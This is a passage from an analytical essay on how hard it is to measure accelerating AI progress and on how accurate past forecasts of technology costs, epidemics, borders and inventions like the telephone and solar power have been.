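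The list has two results in 2025 and six in 2026, four of them within six weeks. If eight independent results fell at random over the whole period, the chance of at least four landing in the last six weeks would be less than one in a thousand. But the six weeks were chosen after seeing the results, and the results are not independent, because one new generation of models can produce several proofs at about the same time.

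The objections to milestone lists also apply to this selection. A list made in December 2026 will favor results from autumn 2026. Excluding contests would leave one result in 2025 and five in 2026, while counting every Erdős problem that AI solved would produce a longer list of much smaller results.

The growing difficulty of the problems is better evidence of progress than the number solved. Olympiad problems are meant for talented students to solve in a few hours, while the Riemann hypothesis had remained unproved since 1859. AI clearly became much better at mathematics, but a burst of discoveries doesn't show that its ability improved at an accelerating rate. If many famous problems are about equally hard, steady improvement could let AI solve them all within a few months. The number solved could later fall even as AI kept improving, because fewer famous problems would be left.

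### Why measurement gets harder as models improve

Once models answer almost every question on a test correctly, the test stops showing how fast they are improving. If a model's error rate falls from 4% to 2%, it makes half as many mistakes, but its score rises by only two points, and a much better model could score at most two points higher.

Time horizons have a similar limit. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less (*February 2026 progress report*, METR, 2026), so METR has to extend its curve beyond most of the data to estimate a longer horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The upper figure is about 13 times the lower one, a difference of more than a year of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The uncertainty about a single model could therefore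 hide a sudden speed-up or slowdown of several months.

Longer tasks reduce the uncertainty but are expensive, because timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, in roughly nine months. Researchers would have to design and test month-long tasks well before then. They would also have to pay experts to score work that requires judgment, and the experts may disagree.

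Comparisons with people who don't use AI are getting harder too. METR had trouble with its follow-up trial because developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and as AI becomes more useful, the remaining volunteers will be less and less typical.

Companies also keep some of the most informative data private. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise kept its earlier pace. If companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, public measurements will show an acceleration months late, and the delay will matter more as progress gets faster.

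## Whether forecast error grows with elapsed time or with the amount of change

If three years' worth of progress happens in one year, a one-year forecast may become as hard as a three-year forecast used to be. This would happen if errors come from the change itself, because every new product or discovery brings its own surprises, but not if they come mainly from events on a fixed schedule, such as elections and annual budgets. The source of the errors also determines how much better forecasting, by humans or AI, can make up for faster change.

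### Errors in forecasts of technology costs

Cost records for earlier technologies are useful here because the technologies improved at very different speeds. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They assumed that the logarithm of each cost follows a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it falls by the technology's usual amount, plus or minus a random shock that later years don't undo. To forecast costs, they averaged the last m yearly changes in the logarithm and assumed that it would keep falling at that rate.

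Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. Over τ years there are τ new shocks, which together have a variance of τK², where K is the typical size of one shock. The forecaster may also have misjudged the trend, because an average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m. Extending that trend over τ years multiplies the mistake by τ and its variance by τ². Adding the two gives

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

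When a forecaster estimates the trend from ten past changes, mistakes in that estimate account for 9% of the error variance in a one-year forecast, half in a ten-year forecast and two-thirds in a 20-year forecast.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond went back to every possible year in the records, fitted a trend to the previous five changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at almost every horizon. The test was a little easier than real forecasting because they had excluded 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not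 have known which technologies those would be.

Forecasters can predict a technology's cost from how much of it has been produced instead of how much time has passed. Under Wright's law, a rule from 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles, so it falls faster when factories produce more. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based on time, and their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. But this is little evidence about which method would work better during an acceleration, because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially for long periods, and the two methods give similar forecasts under that kind of growth.

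### Three years of change in one

Suppose a forecaster has ten years of data when progress triples in speed, and triples the forecast trend to match. If each unit of progress brings as much noise as before, the next year contains as many shocks as three earlier years. The variance of a one-year forecast rises from K²(1 + 1/10), or 1.1K², to K²(3 + 9/10), or 3.9K², where K is the typical yearly shock before the acceleration. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of √(3.9/1.1), or about 1.9. For solar panels, whose typical yearly shock was about 15%, the one-year error would rise from about 17% to 34%. With the correlation between years that best matched Farmer and Lafond's data, the factor would be 2.4.

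If noise depends only on elapsed time, a one-year forecast still faces just one year's worth of shocks. Its error nevertheless rises by a factor of 1.3, because tripling the estimated trend also triples any mistake in it. After ten years at the new pace, the forecaster could measure the new trend directly, and the error would return to its old size.

| How noise behaves | Growth in one-year error, with the old trend tripled | Growth in one-year error, after ten years at the new pace |
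|---|---|---|
| It scales with change | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| It scales with calendar time | 1.3 times | none |

The cost data favor the top row. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also noisier. In logarithms,

typical yearly shock ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement

with an R² of 0.87. By this formula, tripling the yearly improvement from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the typical shock 2.6 times as large, which is more than even the top row assumes. However, the formula compares different technologies and doesn't follow any one of them as it speeds up. Farmer and Lafond suggest that investors may accept more risk in return for faster progress, or that fast progress may amplify fluctuations. Only the second explanation implies that a technology becomes noisier when it accelerates.

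All these figures assume that the forecaster knows the new pace, and not knowing it can cause a larger error than the extra noise does. The natural logarithm of transistor cost fell by about 0.5 a year. If that rate tripled and a forecaster kept using the old one, the forecast would be off by a factor of 2.7 after one year, even without any shocks. Noise and a misjudged trend together would typically put the forecast off by a factor of 1.6.

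### Levels and dates

For a quantity that grows exponentially, a level error and a date error are the same mistake in different units. If the level error is the ratio between the forecast and the true value, then

logarithm of the level error = growth rate × date error

Suppose someone forecasts that AI will reach a task time horizon of 100 hours on a certain date, and AI reaches that horizon six months late. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the horizon on the forecast date would be about 55 hours, so the forecast would be too high by a factor of 1.8. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would be about 32 hours, and the forecast would be too high by a factor of 3.2.

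| Doubling time | Level error if the date is six months out | Date error if the level is out by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 2 years |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 7 months |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 3.6 months |

Fast change can therefore make forecasts of quantities worse without making forecasts of dates worse. In the earlier calculation, the typical level error rose 1.9-fold when growth tripled, so the date error fell by more than a third. Across technologies, a typical yearly shock also equals fewer months of progress when improvement is faster: about 21 months for a technology that improves by 0.02 a year in logarithms, 12 months at 0.1, and 10 months at 0.5.

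Whether an error in the date or in the level matters depends on the decision. A government that wants a law in place before AI can do a certain job needs to predict when AI will be able to do it. A company deciding how much computing power to have ready on a particular day needs to predict how much it will use, which gets harder as growth speeds up. Both will predict badly if they don't foresee the acceleration at all. For example, someone who expects an event in three years will be two years off if progress becomes three times as fast and the event happens in one.

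When progress comes in jumps, a small error in the forecast level can mean a large error in the forecast date. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used about 1.74 million records of electronic components to track the best products on sale. In a detailed study of 29 capabilities, it counted a year as an advance if the leading products improved by more than about 26%. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the total logarithmic gain. Steady progress would give 33%, but choosing periods that began with a large gain somewhat biases the comparison. If a forecast is slightly too high, products may not reach the predicted level until the next jump, which may be years away.

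M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the jumps in a larger set of 204 capabilities. Adding data on the mix of products, competition between manufacturers and changes in what was on sale did not improve forecasts based only on the history of the leading products.

### Curves that head for infinity

If the rate follows the hyperbola C/(t* − t), a forecast that places t*, the date at which the rate becomes infinite, one year too late will be one year late on the date of reaching any given rate, however steep the curve is. But its error in the rate at a given time grows without limit as that time approaches t*.

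| Years left until t* | Rate if t* is one year later | Rate if t* is one year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% lower | 1% higher |
| 10 | 9% lower | 11% higher |
| 5 | 17% lower | 25% higher |
| 2 | 33% lower | twice as high |
| 1 | 50% lower | infinite |

A century before the infinity date, someone could be wrong about it by five years and still estimate the current rate to within about 5%. Two years before, the same accuracy would require knowing the date to within about five weeks. Korotayev's milestone curve gives about one milestone a year at the start of 2027 if the infinity date is 2029, but two-thirds of one if it is 2030.

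### Sudden shifts in the average

Fast but steady growth is fairly easy to extrapolate. Clements and Hendry (2008) argue in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* that forecasts fail mainly when the average of a series suddenly moves, which they call a location shift. They count a forecast as a failure when it is significantly less accurate than the model's past performance would suggest. A forecast of something very volatile may therefore be poor without being a failure, because large errors were expected.

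They illustrate the point with a simulated economy of two variables, each of which depends on the previous values of both. First they changed every coefficient in the equations by 30 to 100 times the size of a typical shock while keeping the long-run averages the same, and the graph looked almost identical to the original. Then they changed only the averages, by three times the size of a typical shock, and the graph changed drastically. The relationships between variables can therefore change a great deal without ruining a forecast, as long as the averages stay the same. This weakens the argument that forecasts must fail when many things start affecting each other in new ways, though a two-variable simulation is much simpler than world politics.

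Their real example is a mid-1980s model of Britain's M1, which is roughly cash plus the money in checking accounts. The model's equation had held steady for almost a decade. In 1984 a change in the law led banks to start paying interest on checking accounts, which gave people a reason to keep more money in them. The model did not account for this interest, so each quarter it forecast that people would return to their old habits and that M1, adjusted for inflation, would fall. Inflation-adjusted M1 was in fact rising at the fastest rate on record, and almost all the results fell outside the model's 95% intervals.

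Forecasters can't avoid the first error after a shift they had no reason to expect, but they can avoid repeating it. They can add the latest error to the next forecast, or forecast from recent changes without assuming a return to an old average. When Clements and Hendry rewrote the M1 model in terms of changes, the persistent error disappeared. Both remedies make forecasts less precise, especially over long horizons. In one comparison they cite, the Norwegian central bank's model was more accurate over 12 quarters than a simple method that assumed the latest growth rate would continue. The simple method was more accurate when the researchers divided the same period into three and started new forecasts in each part.

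An acceleration is a location shift in the growth rate. Suppose the doubling time of AI time horizons suddenly falls from seven months to 3.6, and a forecaster keeps using seven. After a year, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 3.1. If the forecaster restarts from the true level after six months but keeps the old doubling time, the error at the end of the year falls to a factor of 1.75, but only a new estimate of the growth rate would remove it.

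A forecaster who uses only the last two yearly changes will notice an acceleration much sooner than one who uses ten, but will make larger errors if there is no acceleration. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, the typical error is then only 17% larger for a one-year forecast, but 73% larger for a ten-year forecast. In their cost data, longer histories gave better forecasts, even with as many as 35 yearly changes, though only five technologies had records that long. Large shifts in trend must have been fairly uncommon in those technologies, and people forecasting AI can't count on the same stability.

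### COVID-19 forecasts

Epidemics give researchers many more chances than technology does to test forecasts during fast growth. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. It compared each team's forecasts with a baseline that held cases at the latest weekly figure. Only seven of 22 teams beat this baseline when forecasting for states and territories.

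COVID-19 case forecasts were worst when cases were changing quickly. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained the true number less than half the time. Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks into rises, peaks, falls and troughs, and adjusted for the number of cases, because larger numbers bring larger errors. Most teams' forecasts were worst during rises and next worst during falls. Forecasts were also worse four weeks ahead than one week ahead, so elapsed time and the speed of change both mattered.

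Most teams' forecasts were too low during rises and too high during falls. In several waves they predicted an increase, but a smaller one than occurred. They were also overconfident, and during rises and falls the flat baseline beat most of them because its intervals were wider, even though it was wrong about the direction. A forecaster who doesn't know how fast things will change may do better by widening the intervals than by refining the central estimate.

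Forecasts scored relatively well at peaks, but teams predicted further increases more often for peak weeks than for any other phase, and many therefore missed the turning point. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* also found that turning points in case numbers were very hard to predict. Two Polish models were rare exceptions. They simulated the epidemic in detail, used experience from earlier restrictions in Poland, and predicted a fall in cases there. Forecasts of deaths were generally more successful in both studies because cases rise before deaths do. AI forecasters would benefit from a similar early signal, such as tests of models before their release.

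These results support the view that error depends on the amount of change, but they don't show whether the error came from fast growth or from changes in the growth rate. New variants and people's reactions kept changing how quickly the virus spread, and only three of the 26 models included changes in behavior during the forecast period.

### Borders and nuclear weapons

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-range political forecasts in 1988 and 1997. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored them at horizons of five, ten and 25 years. The forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers or that their borders would change, including through secession. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better.

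| Subject | Horizon | Share of cases that changed | Forecasters' score | Score for always expecting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 years | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 years | 10% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status | 25 years | 12% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.23 |

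Error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons, so elapsed time can't be the whole explanation. Error tracked the amount of change much more closely. After ten years, 10% of the nuclear cases had changed and the error score was 0.05. Borders took five years to reach 10%, with a score of 0.06. Nuclear forecasts over 25 years and border forecasts over ten had almost the same share of changes, and both scored 0.07.

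Part of this match comes from how Brier scores are calculated. When few things change, anyone who gives change a low probability will score well, and more frequent change leaves more room for error. The sample is also tiny, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were also more accurate than other forecasters at 25 years, scoring 0.05 against 0.08, but specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the causes of proliferation may be better understood, since building a bomb depends on well-known engineering. A fast-changing field might therefore remain fairly predictable if people understand what causes the changes.

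The researchers extended their fitted curves beyond 25 years and projected that border forecasts would become no better than giving everything a 50% chance after slightly more than 50 years. If error depended only on the amount of change, and borders began to change ten times as often, forecasters would reach that point in about five years. The researchers expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change is itself unstable, for example after a sudden surge in border changes. They can't test this with their data, because they chose slow-moving subjects and the forecasts covered what they call a placid period of history.

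## How forecasts of earlier technological transitions turned out

Tetlock's forecasters lived through a calm period for borders and nuclear weapons, but other people made forecasts during industrial revolutions and the rise of electronics. Those forecasts could be wrong about direction (whether something would happen at all), quantity or date, or social effect (what people would do with it). A single success rate doesn't show which of these errors a forecaster made.

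### Economists who expected growth to stop

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year James Watt's improved steam engines went into commercial use. Smith and two later economists, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, thought every economy would eventually stop growing. The historian E. A. Wrigley explains why in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010). Nearly everything people used came from the land, including food, fuel, wool, timber and fodder for horses. A growing population would have to farm poorer soil or work the good soil harder, so each extra worker would add less food than the one before. Profits would fall until nobody had much reason to invest, and the economy would settle into a "stationary state" with low wages and little or no growth.

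British output per person is now more than ten times as high as it was in 1800, so the economists were wrong about the direction of change. Wrigley thinks they understood the old economy well but didn't see that coal was freeing England from that economy's limits. By the 1850s coal supplied more than 90% of the energy people used in England and Wales. Replacing that coal with firewood would have required a forest about one and a half times the size of the two countries.

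Extending a trend would have helped only a forecaster who chose the right one. Output per person grew by a fraction of a percent a year in the eighteenth century, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have missed the acceleration. By 1700, coal use had been rising for more than a century and coal supplied about half of England's energy, but few people had reason to think that coal mattered more than harvests. Von Foerster's population forecast failed in the opposite way, by extending a trend that had lasted for centuries and then ended.

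The economists gave no date for the stationary state, and Ricardo hoped that England was still far from it, so their forecast arguably hasn't failed yet.

### The telephone

*Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, compares early predictions about the telephone with what happened. One of the best came from the telephone's inventor, Alexander Graham Bell. In 1878, when most telephones connected only two places, he wrote to potential British investors about a network that would link homes, shops and offices through a central exchange, and eventually link cities. Telephone networks did develop broadly this way, but his letter gave no timetable, and only about half of American households had a telephone at the end of the Second World War.

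William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain needed the telephone less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. His prediction has been widely ridiculed and was wrong in the long run, though Britain did adopt the telephone much more slowly than the United States. Pool found that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with an understanding of the market. Preece considered the market too, but he compared the telephone only with messengers, and people ended up making calls for which they would never have hired one.

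The telephone's social effects were harder to predict. John Carty, a telephone engineer, argued in 1908 that skyscrapers would be impractical without telephones, because messengers would fill the elevators. Other people expected the telephone to let businesses and families leave the city. Pool concluded that it had both effects. Someone who had known exactly how many telephones there would be in 1940 could still have been wrong about whether cities would become denser or more spread out.

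*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Expertise in the subject made no difference to accuracy.

### The hundred innovations of 1967

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations in *The Year 2000* (1967) that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade the list. The five grades ran from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for "What were they thinking?" (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*).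 An innovation passed if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% did.

The results varied greatly by subject. Albright divided the list into nine fields, including health, materials, defense, aerospace, and computers and communication. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication passed, but no other field did better than about 50%. The experts gave some of their highest grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business, and some of their lowest to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

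Albright attributes the gap to trends. Computing and communications equipment had been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, and each fall in cost let more people experiment with it, which led to further improvements. That seems right about computing, but people in 1967 could see trends in other fields too. Airliners had roughly tripled their speed since the mid-1930s, and today's fly no faster than those of 1967. The economist John Kay makes a similar point about Kahn and Wiener's list. He says someone who had projected past progress in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated progress only in electronics. A forecaster in 1967 would have needed to know which trends would last, and Albright's explanation doesn't provide a way to tell.

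The futurist Andy Hines graded the list and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly happened by 2000 and that another 25% were close. By his count, about half the failures were near misses, so much of the error was in the date or the degree. Some innovations failed for lack of demand. Kay notes that automated grocery stores were technically possible, but people didn't want them.

Kahn and Wiener were also badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. This could mean they expected 90–95% of the list to come true, or only that they thought each of those innovations had a good chance. Muehlhauser favors the first reading because they also published a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with suggested odds between one to five and five to one. Five to one is an 83% chance, so they must have given the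 main list more than that. A forecaster who gave all 100 innovations a 90% chance, and saw 45 of them happen, would have a Brier score of 0.90 on the 0-to-2 scale. Giving each a 50% chance would have scored 0.50.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the world of 2009 in detail. He graded these predictions himself, and volunteers later graded them independently.

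| Grader | Statements | True or nearly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |

Kurzweil graded the remaining statements as partly correct, and the volunteers graded the rest of theirs as impossible to decide. The first row comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the second from Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), and the volunteers' grades from Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). The first group of volunteers included anyone who answered a public call and completed some of the grading. Armstrong gave each of them the statements in a different random order so that people who stopped early would not all have graded the same ones.

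Kurzweil gives his predictions higher grades partly because he interprets their wording generously. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he counts this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players on their sleeves. He also grades a prediction as "essentially correct" if he expects it to come true within a few years, reasoning that his book made predictions by decade. IEEE Spectrum disputes his claim that three-dimensional computer chips were in common use by 2009, because they were a niche product. A market survey forecast that they would make up only about 6% of the market outside memory chips by 2015.

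Kurzweil considers his graphs his most important predictions. They show the amount of computing a dollar buys rising exponentially for more than a century, and he reports that this continued through 2008. He adds that nobody can predict which company or technical standard will win. His book's predictions about how people would use this computing were much less accurate. He expected cars that drove themselves on intelligent highways, and schools where software taught and teachers looked after students' motivation and well-being. He also expected the American economy to grow without interruption through 2019, but that period included the worst recession since the 1930s.

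Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. Volunteers graded 24% of 105 statements as true or weakly true and 67% as false or weakly false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* Many of the failed predictions were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the caller could seem to be in the room. These predictions looked 20 years ahead instead of ten, so some loss of accuracy was likely. But the drop can't all be attributed to the longer horizon, because the two sets of predictions covered different things and had different graders.

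### Solar power

Kurzweil extended an exponential trend in computing power too far into daily life. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, by contrast underestimated how fast solar power would grow. According to a 2024 essay in *The Economist*, the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2009, and the agency projected that it would have 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, 14 years early, and had 1,419 gigawatts by 2023.

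Going from 23 gigawatts to 244 in 21 years means adding an average of about 10.5 gigawatts a year. At that pace, the world would have had about 170 gigawatts in 2023, roughly an eighth of the true figure. Actual capacity grew by an average of 34% a year between 2009 and 2023, doubling every two years and four months.

The agency repeated the mistake for more than a decade. A well-known chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra compares its successive projections with actual yearly additions. In each projection, additions stay roughly flat from the starting point, while actual additions keep climbing. Each new projection started from the latest, higher level, so the agency corrected its past errors in the level but not in the growth rate.

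The IEA's main scenarios assume particular government policies, and the agency says they are not forecasts. That is a fair defense of any one projection, since subsidies in Germany and later in China did a lot to expand the industry, but a weaker defense of a long run of errors in the same direction. By then, governments' habit of adding new policies was part of the trend, and falling costs also made each new policy cheaper to adopt.

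Even some optimistic forecasts of solar power were too low. Greenpeace published a scenario in 2009 with 921 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, and the world passed that in about 2022. Both the agency and Greenpeace correctly predicted that solar power would grow but badly underestimated how much.

### The large reviews

Three reviews cover many forecasts at once, and their success rates range from 14% to 76%.

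| Review | Forecasts | Standard for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | Event happens close to the forecast date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 years or more ahead | The same | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on several subjects, 10 years or more ahead | The same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology, 20–30 years ahead | Technology exists by the forecast date | 76% |

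*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) and *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), ten senior US Army scientists judged whether technologies forecast in the 1990s for 2020 would exist by then. A technology counted if someone in any developed country had a fully tested system, a product on sale or an experimental version in use, and the scientists could give partial credit.

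The same forecast can pass one of these standards and fail the other. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain drone in 2020, and one went on sale in 2005. The forecast would fail the 30% rule because the drone arrived well before the window opened in mid-2012. Kott and Perconti would have counted it as entirely true. Their standard depends much more on direction than on date, which probably explains much of the gap between 76% and 14%.

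Kott and Perconti's list also includes forecasts that contradict each other. One author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, and another expected no such guns on aircraft or ground vehicles. Exactly one of the two had to be right, unless such guns appeared on ground vehicles but not on aircraft. Because a pair like this will usually score one success out of two, that score is little evidence of foresight. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) gives the accuracy as 76% or better, depending on the definition of an accurate forecast. It was 89% under the loosest definition, which required only that a forecast point to a promising area of research.

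Comparing forecasts within their list is more informative because the same experts applied the same standard throughout. The 38 forecasts about sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems averaged 0.87 out of 1, while the 43 about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. This matches Albright's result for a different period and different forecasters. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they couldn't explain why from their data.

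Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, and could check 435. The success rate was 41% for population and related subjects, 37% for technology and 18% for the economy. Technology usually changes faster than the economy, so speed alone can't explain these differences. The forecasting method might explain them, because more than half the economic forecasts came from scenarios, which did poorly in general.

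Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert opinion. This gap could easily be due to differences between a few groups of authors rather than between the methods. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a single 1964 report by the research organization RAND. The trend forecasts came from three documents, including one by NASA that was right 68% of the time and another that was right only 20% of the time.

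In Mullins's final sample, 67% of the events in trend forecasts eventually happened, compared with 33% of those in expert forecasts. Trend forecasts were also closer on timing, missing the date by an average of about five years, compared with ten for expert forecasts. These results don't support the earlier conclusion by Fye and colleagues that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

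The two reviews also disagree about how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon. Fye and colleagues found much lower accuracy beyond ten years. Mullins found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years. The 30% rule gives long forecasts more room for error, allowing three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year one. A flat success rate under this rule means date errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon.

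Mullins also compared the forecasts with random guessing. Suppose a guesser picks a date 20 years ahead and the event is equally likely to happen in any of the next 59 years. With an allowed window of 12 years, the guess will succeed about a fifth of the time. Averaged over different horizons, the success rate was 21%. Mullins concludes that all seven forecasting methods beat this, but expert opinion scored only 17% in the final sample, and one minor method scored 13%. The statistical test couldn't show that these two were worse than guessing, but that doesn't mean they were better. The other five clearly beat 21%. It is less clear that this is impressive, since random guessing is a very weak baseline, and one of a kind that Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds unconvincing.

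### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Muehlhauser worked for the foundation that commissioned Mullins's review, and he had hoped to find out how far to rely on long-range forecasts. He concluded that he could learn very little from past forecasts. Many are too vague to grade, and few state how confident the forecaster was. Usually nobody recorded what an ordinary person or a simple trend line would have predicted at the time, so graders can't tell an easy forecast from a hard one.

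The 1964 RAND report predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define reliable. It also predicted a central store of data with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A third forecast predicted that the army would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although soldiers had been using bazookas since 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood this forecast. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives "robotics will become more important" as an example of a claim that almost any later development would seem to confirm.

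Graders also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the prediction scored 50% even though intelligent roads were not in use. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score. If four predictions depend on the same invention and it never arrives, a grader who counts them separately records four failures instead of one.

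Easy predictions raise a score in the same way. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed a number of futurists and found that the economist Bryan Caplan had been right every time. Luu attributes this to Caplan's very conservative predictions and his habit of betting against people who had made bad ones. Such a record isn't evidence that anyone can foresee a technological transition.

Forecasters tend to score their own predictions higher than outsiders do. Hines reports that he and his colleagues scored their own forecasts at about 67%, as did another futurist, and he was surprised when outsiders scored Kahn and Wiener's below 50%. An outsider who didn't know that a product was already on sale in Japan could mark a correct prediction as false. Such mistakes may have lowered Kurzweil's independent scores somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for the gap of more than 40 percentage points between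 those scores and his own.

The forecasts people remember are a selected sample. Bell's letter is remembered because he was right and Preece's remark about messenger boys because he was wrong, while most predictions from the 1870s are forgotten. Newspapers celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions about 2014, but Kott and Perconti knew of no study that had counted how many were right and wrong. Muehlhauser points out that in arguments about long-range forecasting, optimists list successes like these and pessimists list failures.

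Even systematic reviews miss many failed forecasts. Mullins could not verify 43% of the forecasts that were clear enough to grade, and the ones researchers can check are likely to be about things governments already count. He found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this is based only on the 236 events that had happened, out of a final sample of 423 forecasts. Some of the remaining forecasts said that things would stay the same, so they have no date error. The others predicted events that hadn't happened by their dates and may never happen, and including them would make forecasters look too optimistic about timing.

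None of these reviews counts the important technologies that nobody predicted, so a forecaster could score 100% on ten predictions and still miss the most important invention of the period. Kott and Perconti consider this a serious limitation of their own study, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it never expected.

### Fast change or missing trends

These cases can help determine whether forecast errors were larger where technology changed faster or where forecasters had no steady trend to follow.

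| Forecast | Pace of change | Steady trend to follow | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical economists on growth | Slow, then much faster | Yes, in coal, but they didn't use it | Direction |
| Telephone | Moderate | Very little data at first | Social effect |
| Kahn and Wiener on computing | Very fast | Yes | Few errors of direction |
| Kahn and Wiener on other fields | Mostly slower | Several that soon ended | Direction and date |
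| Kurzweil on how people use computers | Very fast | Only in computing power | Date and social effect |
| IEA on solar power | Very fast | Yes, but the agency didn't extend it | Quantity |

The speed of change alone is a poor guide to which forecasts failed. Computing changed faster than almost anything else on Kahn and Wiener's list, yet their forecasts of it were their most accurate. Solar power also grew quickly and steadily, but a long run of official projections was far too low. Kahn and Wiener did better because they extended the trend and the official forecasters didn't. Kurzweil's excellent trend for computing power helped him much less in forecasting schools and highways because it didn't measure those.

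A steady trend therefore seems to matter more for accurate forecasts than the pace of change, provided that forecasters use the trend and that it measures what they want to predict. But this pattern rests on only a few cases, and hindsight makes it look clearer than it was. Computing now counts as a field with a steady trend because its trend lasted. If chip makers had reached a physical limit in 1975, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers might have failed like those about undersea colonies. Tests of Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors have the same weakness when they include only technologies whose costs kept falling.

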